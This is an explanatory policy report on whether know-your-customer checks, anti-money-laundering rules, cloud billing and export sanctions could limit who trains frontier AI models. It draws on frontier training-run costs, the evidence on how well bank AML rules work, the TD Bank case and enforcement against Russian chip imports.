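# Can banks, cloud billing and sanctions limit who trains frontier AI models?

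## How a frontier training run is paid for, and who could refuse it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train such models on tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and the chips alone cost hundreds of millions of dollars to use. Few companies design these chips, and few data centres can house so many of them. Governments and researchers have therefore asked whether the firms that sell, rent or finance the chips could check who their customers are and turn some away.

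Banks already follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who its customer is, and often who owns the customer, before and while serving it. A financial chokepoint is a service that many payments or purchases must pass through and that has only a few providers, which a government can order to refuse a customer. Using chip sellers and cloud companies as chokepoints is part of compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or observing access to chips and data centres. Most of the experience so far comes from US efforts to keep advanced chips from China. It is harder to say whether the same checks could enforce a limit on American developers, which depends a good deal on how the chips and the money move.

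### The size of the bill

Training consists of an enormous number of simple additions and multiplications, usually counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Bhatia (2026) explains in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* that the total for a run depends roughly on the size of the model and the amount of data.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip that many companies still rent, would cost about $140 million to $210 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at its peak, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of that. Each chip then performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the run needs about 70 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90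 days would take about 32,500 chips.

Rents in late 2026 are within or above that range, depending on the seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October price of $2.74 per chip-hour for transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The example run would cost about $190 million at the transaction price and $250 million at the advertised one. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) reports that Amazon lists reserved blocks of H100s at $5.97 per chip-hour, prepaid. That price would more than double the $190 million bill.

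Nobody can count on renting 32,500 chips for exactly 90 days. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in early 2026 where even 64 H100s were hard to find and most large providers wanted contracts of at least a year. The price on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. At that price, leasing 32,500 chips for a year comes to about $670 million. Providers typically ask for 25% in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so the first payment would be near $170 million. A newly founded company would have trouble explaining a payment of that size to its bank, but a subsidiary of a large internet group might not.

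Frontier training runs are now much larger than this example. The research institute Epoch AI counted xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. Bhatia puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at nearly 10^27, about ten times the example. These are outside estimates, since the developers no longer publish the details. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive spoke of plans for 400,000. A run of 10^27 would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion on H100s at the rents above. Astra ran on newer and faster chips, so OpenAI needed fewer.

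Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A legal threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP therefore covers the two or three richest developers at first, but soon covers many others. The threshold also leaves out much of what developers spend. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but more for its development as a whole, including experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

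### Two ways to get the chips

A developer can buy chips instead of renting them. Nvidia designs the chips and sells most of them to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which build servers that hold eight H100s each. The server maker sells to a data centre operator, or to a distributor that finds the operator. Freight companies deliver the hardware, and banks process the payment at every step. The example run would fill about 4,060 servers. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100 card, so the chips would cost $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, excluding servers, networking and a building. That is several times the rental bill, though the buyer still owns the chips when the run ends.

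A developer can also rent chips from the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from newer firms known as neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. SemiAnalysis divides the market by length of contract. Rentals of under three months are mostly leftover capacity, and contracts of up to about three years serve smaller AI companies. Deals of four or five years go mostly to the big AI developers, which take 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newer chips at a time. In those long deals, the developer usually rents the bare machines and installs its own software, so the provider can see little of what the developer does with them.

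The company that signs the contract may not be the one training the model. Large clouds often rent a neocloud's chips and resell the time to an AI developer, because a neocloud can borrow cheaply when its tenant is a large cloud. SemiAnalysis also heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting them. Both are ordinary business practices that put another company between the owner of the chips and the user.

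| Step | Who gets the money | Whose name the seller has | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to a server maker | Chip designer | The server maker's, and the final buyer's if the designer asks | Chip designer |
| Servers to a distributor | Server maker | The distributor's, and whatever end user the distributor declares | Server maker |
| Servers to a data centre | Distributor | The company that signs the order, possibly a front for someone else | Distributor or freight company |
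| Chip time to a customer | Cloud company | The account holder's | Cloud company |
| Chip time resold | Reseller | The customer's, while the cloud company may know only the reseller | Reseller, or a cloud company that forbids resale |
| Any payment above | The seller, through its bank | The two account holders' | Either bank |

The useful evidence is spread along this chain. A freight company has the delivery address, for example, and a bank knows who paid. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises banks to look for payers that do not match the end user on the shipping papers, and for young companies that start making large cross-border payments just after a new export control. It advises data centre operators to check that a customer's power, cooling and floor space could support the chips it claims to run. This advice is sensible,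 but a bank that only carries out a transfer does not normally receive the shipping papers, and a distributor does not normally see whose money funded the buyer's account.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. This concentration makes enforcement easier because an enforcer could cover most of the compute by contacting five firms. But the remaining 29% is still far more than a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. For comparison, the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, and the example run would use less than 5% of it.

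### Developers with their own data centres

The largest developers get their compute differently from ordinary cloud customers. Google and Meta own data centres and train in them. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, citing the news site The Information, that Anthropic has signed about $530 billion of data centre leases. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI, a rival developer.

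An identity check adds nothing when a developer rents a dedicated data centre, because the landlord already knows who the tenant is and may have designed the building to the tenant's wishes. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, there is no outside supplier of computing time to check it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal to bring bank-style checks to the cloud, suggested that large technology companies might also have to monitor and record their internal use of AI chips. That would extend the checks to these companies, but they would be reporting on themselves, and a government would need inspectors or some outside measurement to know whether the records were true.

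Lenders have some influence over these developers, because neoclouds use long contracts with them to borrow for construction, but that influence is imprecise. A bank can decline to finance a data center, but it makes that decision years before anyone knows what models will be trained there. Once the loan is agreed and the data center is built, a particular training run can start without a separate payment.

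Checks on ordinary customers would still cover a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half. A company that wants to reach the frontier without its own data centres has to rent its compute from the rest.

### What kind of limit

Governments might want such checks to enforce quite different things, and a check that serves one aim can be nearly useless for another.

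The US has mostly tried to keep out named foreign firms. To do that, a seller needs to know the customer's identity and its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The size of the purchase matters less. The obvious way around this is for a barred firm to buy through a front company, a business that hides the real buyer, so the restrictions depend on how well sellers can detect front companies.

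A government could instead require notice of large training runs, whoever conducts them. This would require measuring customers' use as well as verifying their identity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, treats three technical tasks as separate: verifying identity, telling training apart from other uses such as answering users' questions (workload classification), and adding up how much computing a customer has used (compute accounting). A customer could spread its use over several accounts or providers so that none of them reaches the threshold, although chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and distance slows them down. An honest developer has little reason to do this just to avoid filing a notice.

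A cap on training that applies to every developer requires much more. The enforcer must know a developer's total computing use across all suppliers, including its own data centres and those abroad, and someone must then refuse a familiar, lawful customer that pays its bills. KYC is best at identifying customers, but under a general cap everybody already knows who the customer is.

### Goods, money and services

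Three US agencies hold most of the relevant powers, each over different things. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls goods, software and technology. Whether an export needs a BIS licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which bars anyone from sending controlled US goods to the listed parties without a licence but does not freeze their money.

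The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions. When it puts a party on its SDN list, US banks must freeze that party's assets and US persons may not deal with it. FinCEN, another Treasury bureau, mostly gathers information. It writes many of the anti-money-laundering rules that make banks identify customers and monitor transactions, and it receives the confidential reports that banks file when they suspect a crime. So a Chinese AI company on the Entity List but not the SDN list can still hold and spend dollars. Its bank has to watch for payments for smuggled chips, but is under no blanket order to turn the company away.

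This scheme does not cover rented computing well. A Chinese company that is barred from receiving an H100 in Shenzhen can still use one in another country over a network. BIS has not interpreted its powers as covering cloud services. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the policy institute IAPS, traces that interpretation to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. IAPS cites reports that China might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s this way, which would raise its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

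The act named in IAPS's title, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS clear authority over remote access. The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service (renting servers, storage and networks over the internet), and IAPS objects that a customer could train the same model on a managed platform instead. BIS already restricts some remote access by attaching conditions to hardware sales. Under a January 2026 rule on selling certain older chips to China, a licence limits whom the recipient may serve remotely. The identity checks that the US government proposed for the cloud in 2024 and the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips are part of the same effort.

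### Judging a check

How well any of these measures works depends partly on which firm must do the checking and what that firm can see. From a passport scan and a credit card number, a cloud company learns something about the account holder but not who will use the chips.

The check's effect also depends on how much a determined buyer must spend to get around it, relative to the price of the run. If a front company and a cooperative middleman add 10% to a $190 million rental, the check acts as a modest tax that a developer with that kind of budget will pay. Delay and the risk of losing the chips halfway through training may each hurt such a developer more than the added cost.

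Firms that fail to check their buyers can be penalized, but the amounts vary widely. Morrison Foerster reports a $1.5 million settlement in January 2026 with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List. In July 2025, a US maker of chip-design software that had exported to a listed Chinese entity faced a $95 million penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. The smaller sum is less than 1% of a $190 million contract, so a seller could treat it as a cost of doing business. The larger one would wipe out the profit on most such deals, so it could deter a seller who thought there was a fair chance of getting caught.

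## Anti-money-laundering rules in banks: what they require and what they achieve

Proposals for mandatory customer checks at cloud companies draw heavily on banking, where the US government has for more than fifty years relied on private firms to watch their customers. Money laundering means making criminal earnings look lawful, and anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are meant to make that harder.

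### Where the duties come from

The oldest US anti-money-laundering (AML) law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of customers' payments and report cash transactions above $10,000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which added identity checks on new customers and required many more kinds of financial firm to run an AML programme.

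The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989. It first issued its 40 recommendations in April 1990 (RUSI, *Deep Impact?*). They are not a treaty, but member governments inspect one another, and FATF publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks become wary of dealing with listed countries, so governments work hard to stay off the lists. Almost every country now has a system based on the recommendations, according to Ferwerda's *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2018).

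| Duty | Main US origin | FATF recommendation (current numbering) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Patriot Act, section 326 | 10 |
| Beneficial ownership | FinCEN rule of 2016 under the Bank Secrecy Act | 10 and 24 |
| Risk rating | Patriot Act, section 352, and the 2016 rule | 1 |
| Transaction monitoring | Bank Secrecy Act programme rules and the 2016 rule | 10 |
| Suspicious activity report | 1992 amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act | 20 |
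| Record keeping | Bank Secrecy Act | 11 and 16 |
| Penalties | Bank Secrecy Act, strengthened by the Patriot Act | 35 |

### How a bank handles a new customer

Suppose a new American company wants to lease 32,500 chips for a year and needs a bank account to pay the $170 million advance from.

The bank first identifies the company by checking its name, address and tax number against documents such as the certificate of incorporation. This establishes that the company exists, which is an easy test to meet because anyone can form a company in most US states by filing a short form and paying a small fee.

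The bank then asks who owns and controls the company. Under the 2016 rule, in force since 2018, the company must name each individual who owns 25% or more of it, and one individual who controls it. The bank must verify the identities of these people, as FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains. It does not have to prove that they own the company, and may accept the company's own statement unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. If five investors hold 20% each, none of them reaches the threshold, and the bank learns only the name of a manager. A barred developer could also pass this step with genuine documents by having a respectable acquaintance hold the shares on paper.

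The bank then asks what the company does, where it operates and what payments to expect, and uses the answers to give it a risk rating. Each bank writes its own rating scale because no official one exists. If the rating is high, the bank asks more questions, such as where the money came from. The new chip customer, with no revenue and a nine-figure payment, should get a high rating at almost any bank.

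Once an account is open, software compares its transactions with patterns the bank has already defined, called scenarios, such as a string of cash deposits just under $10,000 or money that arrives and leaves on the same day. Staff review the matches and dismiss most of them. Nobody has much experience of what an illicit training run looks like in a bank statement, and a single large transfer to a well-known cloud company looks like an ordinary bill payment.

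If staff suspect a crime involving $5,000 or more, the bank must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN within 30 days of noticing the activity, or 60 days if it cannot name a suspect. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a joint statement of September 2026 in which regulators confirmed that banks can still ask customers about a payment's purpose or the source of funds without breaking SAR secrecy.

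A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not have to stop the payment, and investigators may read the report months later or never. OFAC's sanctions, by contrast, require banks to block a listed party's money at once. A government that copied the SAR for cloud computing would get a record of suspicious rentals but would need a separate power to end them.

Banks must also keep their records, generally for five years, and pass on the sender's details with transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold for cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The withdrawal makes no difference to anyone paying for a frontier training run, because those payments are thousands of times larger than the current threshold.

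Banks that neglect these duties face civil fines from FinCEN and their regulators, or criminal charges from the Justice Department. The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks an adequate programme, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks' Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). A year without one could therefore bring fines of about $180 million under that provision alone.

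### How much criminal money the system stops

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime published the best-known estimate in 2011, putting the money criminals laundered in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion. It estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the laundered money that passed through the financial system, probably around 0.2%.

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1%. It puts compliance spending by banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion a year, a hundred times what authorities intercept, and penalties at another $8 billion.

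These numbers are rough. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that the findings cannot be definitive, and nobody can observe total criminal income. The UN's 0.2% of $1.6 trillion also comes to about $3 billion, so the two estimates may rest on much the same seizure data and should not count as independent confirmation. Banks would also do some of the compliance spending anyway to avoid being defrauded. But the errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion, because authorities would still miss 99% of the money if they recovered ten times as much as Pol estimates.

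A more serious objection is that seizures are the wrong measure. Defenders of AML rules say that they deter some crime and make the rest less profitable, and that neither effect appears in the seizure statistics.

It is hard to test directly whether controls make laundering harder, but if they do, launderers should charge more for it. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Reuter calls the results of the global effort "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" (*Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Maryland Today).

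The price of laundering money may have fallen. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Issues Advisory Highlighting Nexus Between Chinese Money Laundering Networks* quotes prosecutors in one US indictment as saying that Chinese networks launder drug cartels' cash for 0.5% to 2% of the amount, while older methods cost 5% to 10% or more. This is partly because China limits how much foreign currency its citizens can buy, so some of them will pay well for dollars held abroad. A network that sells them the cartels' cash earns money on both sides and can charge the cartels less. The fall in price is therefore weak evidence that bank controls have got worse, but it shows that a determined middleman can get round them cheaply. At 2%, hiding the source of a $190 million chip rental would cost less than $4 million.

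### What investigators get from the reports

The other half of the defence, that bank records help investigators, has better support. Nazzari and Reuter strongly criticise the system as a whole but find that it helps enforcement against criminal enterprises. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) summarises their US evidence that suspicious activity reports frequently support investigations of drug traffickers, human smugglers and others who launder large sums, by adding details or corroborating what investigators already know.

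Officials also use SARs in bulk. In August 2025, for example, FinCEN published an analysis of 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024 that it associated with suspected Chinese laundering networks. The reports covered about $312 billion in suspicious activity. Nobody has proved that all of it was laundering, and some may be counted twice because two banks reported the same money as it passed between them. But FinCEN could see a pattern across the reports that no single bank could have seen in its own accounts.

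With the analysis, FinCEN published an advisory that listed warning signs and gave banks a key term to include in any related report so that analysts could find it. By the time of a later meeting with banks, more than 500 reports had used the term, covering about $7.1 billion in transactions between December 2018 and November 2025, according to FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement*. The advisory helped banks recognise a pattern they had previously missed or described in other words, but many of the transactions were years old, and it could not recover the money.

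A similar system for computing could help an agency find front companies or trace who had trained a model. It would do less to help an agency prevent a training run, unless reports arrived and someone acted on them within weeks.

### Buying an anonymous company

Banks' checks on customers depend on accurate information about who owns a company. Criminals often hide behind shell companies, which have no real assets or operations and are used to hold or move money or goods. Under FATF standards, whoever sets up a company should know its real owner. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether company-formation firms follow this rule, in one of the few field experiments on any part of the AML system.

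The researchers and their assistants posed as customers. They invented 21 identities, some of which should have raised alarm, as one of them explains in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, according to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games*. Each email asked the firm to set up a company and made clear that the customer valued confidentiality. The baseline customer was a consultant from a rich country with little corruption. In other versions, the customer looked like a corrupt official or had a background that suggested terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the versions at random so they could attribute differences in the replies to the content of the emails.

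Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers did not buy the companies, so some of these firms might have asked for documents later. Many other firms never replied, perhaps because they were suspicious or just busy.

In some emails the supposed customer mentioned the international rules, which had no significant effect. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms were less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay extra. Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply, but also less likely to comply. Some firms evidently saw the risk and avoided the customer, while those that replied were no more careful than usual.

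*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), a related study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, found that firms from countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, were significantly less compliant than those in developing countries. This is less surprising given that US law at the time did not require company-formation firms to identify owners, while small tax havens had been under international pressure for years to require it.

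The experiment tested company agents, who face much lighter supervision than banks. A shell company still needs a bank account before it can pay for anything, and the bank may ask harder questions. But the agents have a lot in common with small resellers of chips and computing time: both compete on price, earn money on each sale and rarely hear what the customer did afterwards. A rule that merely informed such resellers of their duties would probably achieve little.

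### TD Bank

A large bank has far more staff and supervision than a company agent, but TD Bank still had one of the worst monitoring failures in US banking history. It was the tenth largest bank in the United States when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*.

TD Bank's monitoring software excluded whole categories of payment, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the clearing system that Americans use for wages and bills. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

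Better software would have solved only part of the problem. Five employees helped one of the networks. Another brought in more than $470 million, with large cash deposits that branch staff could see. It gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about $12 in bribes for every $100,000 laundered. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* adds that the bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, and let more than $5 billion move through accounts after it had decided to close them. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, and executives kept the budget flat while the bank grew.

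ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a FinCEN penalty of $1.3 billion against the bank. The bank also accepted five years of probation and outside monitors. Regulators capped its assets as well, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). The cap may have hurt more than the fines, because a bank that cannot grow loses business to its rivals every year.

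It is less clear whether such penalties deter other banks. Latham & Watkins quote a finding that the monitoring gap went back to at least 2008, so a manager who chose to save money on compliance could expect to be promoted or retired before any penalty came. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's summary of Nazzari and Reuter, virtually every large US and western European bank has paid a large fine for laundering violations. Their review of the literature finds that the fines raise share prices, if they affect them at all. Investors may be relieved that an investigation is over. In August 2026 FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, its second penalty against the firm.

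### Too many reports and too few customers

Penalties do change how banks behave, but they also encourage banks to file useless reports. If a report costs a bank $500 in staff time and failing to report a real crime would cost it $10 million, the bank should report any transaction with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being criminal. Near that threshold, about 19,999 of every 20,000 reports would be useless, but the bank faces no penalty for filing them. Economists call this defensive filing. Előd Takáts used a model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) to show that raising the fine can make reports less informative overall, because investigators can no longer tell which ones the bank took seriously. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day.

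A bank can also protect itself by dropping customers. An account for a small charity or a money-transfer shop may earn the bank a few hundred dollars a year, too little to justify much investigation or the risk of a fine. So banks close accounts for whole classes of customer, a practice known as de-risking, and most of the people who lose service have done nothing wrong. Some banks have cut ties with entire countries. Global Anticorruption Blog gives the example of South Sudan, which has trouble getting international finance because it cannot meet FATF's standards. Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out that the US regime can also intrude on civil liberties in ways that are often hard to see, and that there is very little public debate about it.

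De-risking can also hinder investigators. Latham & Watkins lists, among the facts against TD Bank, its refusal to keep certain accounts open when the government asked it to so that officials could keep watching the networks that used them. An agency in charge of cloud checks would face the same choice between cutting off a suspicious customer and learning who is behind it.

Cloud companies would have similar reasons to over-report and to turn customers away. A university group in a country with a smuggling problem brings a large provider little revenue and some legal risk, and refusing it is the cheapest way to comply.

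### The US loosens its rules

Congress tried to deal with anonymous companies in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Most companies would have to report their owners to FinCEN, and supporters said the information would help authorities uncover abuses of shell companies (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). Banks hoped to use the database to check what customers told them (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*).

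Companies began reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN in 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies through an interim rule, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the change as relief for millions of small businesses and announces that FinCEN will delete the information it already holds on US persons. Foreign companies that register to do business in the US must still report their foreign owners.

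A foreign developer can therefore avoid reporting its owners to FinCEN by forming a new company in Delaware, since US companies are exempt. Only the company's bank will ask who owns it, and the bank has lost the one official source it might have used to check the answer. The law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, suggests that the change may not be permanent. Congress has not repealed the act, so a later administration could restore the reporting duty, though it would have to collect the deleted data again.

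FinCEN is also reducing how often banks must ask companies who owns them. Since February 2026, banks have not had to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. A rule that FinCEN proposed in November would make this permanent, and comments are due by January 19, 2027. Banks would still have to check again if they learned facts that cast doubt on the old information, or if their own risk procedures required it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change because repeating the same questions produced little except annoyance. FinCEN estimates that the affected institutions number 14,554 and open about 5.46 million company accounts a year, according to Gayed's *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (2026). The second figure assumes that each institution opens 1.5 accounts per working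 day.

Most of those repeated checks were probably wasted. Without them, though, someone could buy a quiet old company with a good banking history, and the bank might not notice the change of owner until something else prompted it to check.

Under a larger proposal from April 2026, described in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a bank that has properly set up its AML programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Banks would have to assess their own risks and move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN's director would also get at least 30 days' notice before another regulator took significant action against a bank. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

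Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director described much the same enforcement policy in 2014. Putting it into a regulation would still give banks something to rely on. A bank that no longer risks a ruinous fine for a single missed report has less reason to file thousands of useless ones. TD Bank's conduct would count as systemic on any reading, so the proposal would not have protected it. The harder cases are banks with a respectable programme but one badly run branch, and one such branch is enough for a front company.

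### Why chips may be easier to watch than money

Banks' record with know-your-customer (KYC) checks weakens the case for copying them into cloud computing, but banks have an unusually difficult job because money is interchangeable and easy to divide. A launderer can split $1 million into more than a hundred cash deposits below the reporting threshold, send different people to different banks, and recombine the money later. A training run on 32,500 chips cannot easily be split among a hundred small accounts, because the chips have to work together.

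Banks also have far more customers to check than chip sellers and cloud companies would. The $670 million that the three networks moved through TD Bank equals about $37 for every $1 million in payments the bank failed to monitor. Even a good test produces mostly false alarms at that ratio. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers, 5.46 million new company accounts a year would produce about 54,600 false alarms. If chip sellers and cloud companies signed 500 contracts a year for more than 10,000 chips each, the same check would produce five. An investigator could visit all five customers, and probably the other 495 too.

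If one bank turns a launderer away, the launderer can try thousands of others. But someone who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place has far fewer sellers to approach, and may wait months for another offer in a tight market.

In some ways, barred AI developers are harder to stop than money launderers. Launderers have to keep succeeding for years, so a three-year investigation can still put them out of business. A barred developer may need only one successful training run, which could finish in 90 days. A court can freeze a bank account, but it cannot reliably recover every copy of a trained model. Chips are also easier to hide when a buyer gets them a few servers at a time from several distributors before installing them together.

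A seller can use the size of a contract to decide which customers to examine, but not to identify who owns them. A front company that signs a contract for 32,500 chips will stand out, but if the seller accepts the same kind of ownership statement that banks accept, it may examine the company closely and still misidentify the owner. When a buyer purchases chips and ships them abroad, US agencies have asked banks to look at the goods as well as the owner.

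## Banks and Russia's imports of controlled chips

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and several allies banned sales to Russia of many goods that its weapons makers need. Exporters and customs officers usually enforce such bans. When traders found ways to ship the goods through third countries, the US government turned to banks as well. It first asked American banks for information, and by the end of 2023 it was threatening foreign banks with the loss of their dollar business.

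The allies gave priority to 50 product groups, which they call common high-priority items. Each group has a six-digit code from the Harmonised System (HS), a numbering scheme that customs services use worldwide. Integrated circuits are in the top tier, and the lower tiers include radio equipment, simpler electronic parts, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Many of these parts also go into ordinary civilian products, so it is not unusual for a trading company in Hong Kong or Istanbul to buy them.

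### Asking banks for reports

FinCEN and BIS sent banks a first joint alert in June 2022. It listed 22 red flags, or warning signs of evasion, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The agencies asked banks that noticed these signs to file a suspicious activity report with the key term FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS. A second alert in May 2023 added more red flags and kept the key term, ABA Banking Journal reported.

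In November 2023 the two agencies extended the request to evasion of US export controls anywhere in the world. *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023) gave these reports their own key term, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT. Its red flags include a buyer with no website, a delivery address that seems to belong to a mail centre, and a last-minute change in the country a payment comes from. A bank can check most of these with the payment details and a little research. But the agencies also want banks to notice customers who pay far above the market price or whose purchases do not fit their line of business, which requires knowing what the customers bought.

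### Threatening foreign banks

American banks could see only part of this trade, because many of the sales were between Russian buyers and sellers in China, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allows the Treasury to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. Secondary sanctions are penalties on foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when no US person takes part. A bank gains little by avoiding questions, because under the order the Treasury can punish it even if it acted unknowingly, as the law firm Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions on Foreign Financial* (2024) points out.

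The Treasury can freeze a bank's US assets or cut off its correspondent accounts, the accounts at American banks that it uses to make payments in dollars. A bank that earns $5 million a year from Russian trade and $500 million from business that requires dollars should drop the Russian trade if it sees more than a 1% chance of losing the dollar business over it. A small bank with hardly any dollar business can ignore the same threat.

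At first, a bank had to work out whether a payment involved Russia's military-industrial base. In June 2024 the Treasury widened that term to include everyone whose assets it had blocked under an earlier order on Russia, including the country's largest banks, Sberbank and VTB. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *As Russia Completes Transition to a Full War Economy, Treasury Takes Sweeping* (2024) also lists the foreign locations of several sanctioned Russian banks, including offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, New Delhi and Mumbai.

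This made banks' job much easier. A bank in Dubai cannot tell from a transfer whether the money is for drone parts, but it can see that the other bank is Sberbank. The drawback is that a payment for harmless goods can now be as dangerous to the bank as a payment for chips.

### When financing a sale breaks the law

BIS has a power over banks that is separate from sanctions. General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules bars anyone from selling, buying, transporting, financing or otherwise servicing a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The word "finance" already appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), so the rule applied to banks for many years before it received much attention.

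*Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (BIS, October 2024) explains how the agency applies the rule. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the guidance as the first formal sign that BIS might act against banks directly, including foreign ones.

Suppose a distributor in Turkey sells American-brand processors to a Russian drone maker, and a Turkish bank lends the distributor the money to buy them. US rules cover nearly all chips bound for Russia, wherever they were made, so the distributor breaks the rules if it has no licence. The bank also breaks them if it knows about the sale, even though no American is involved.

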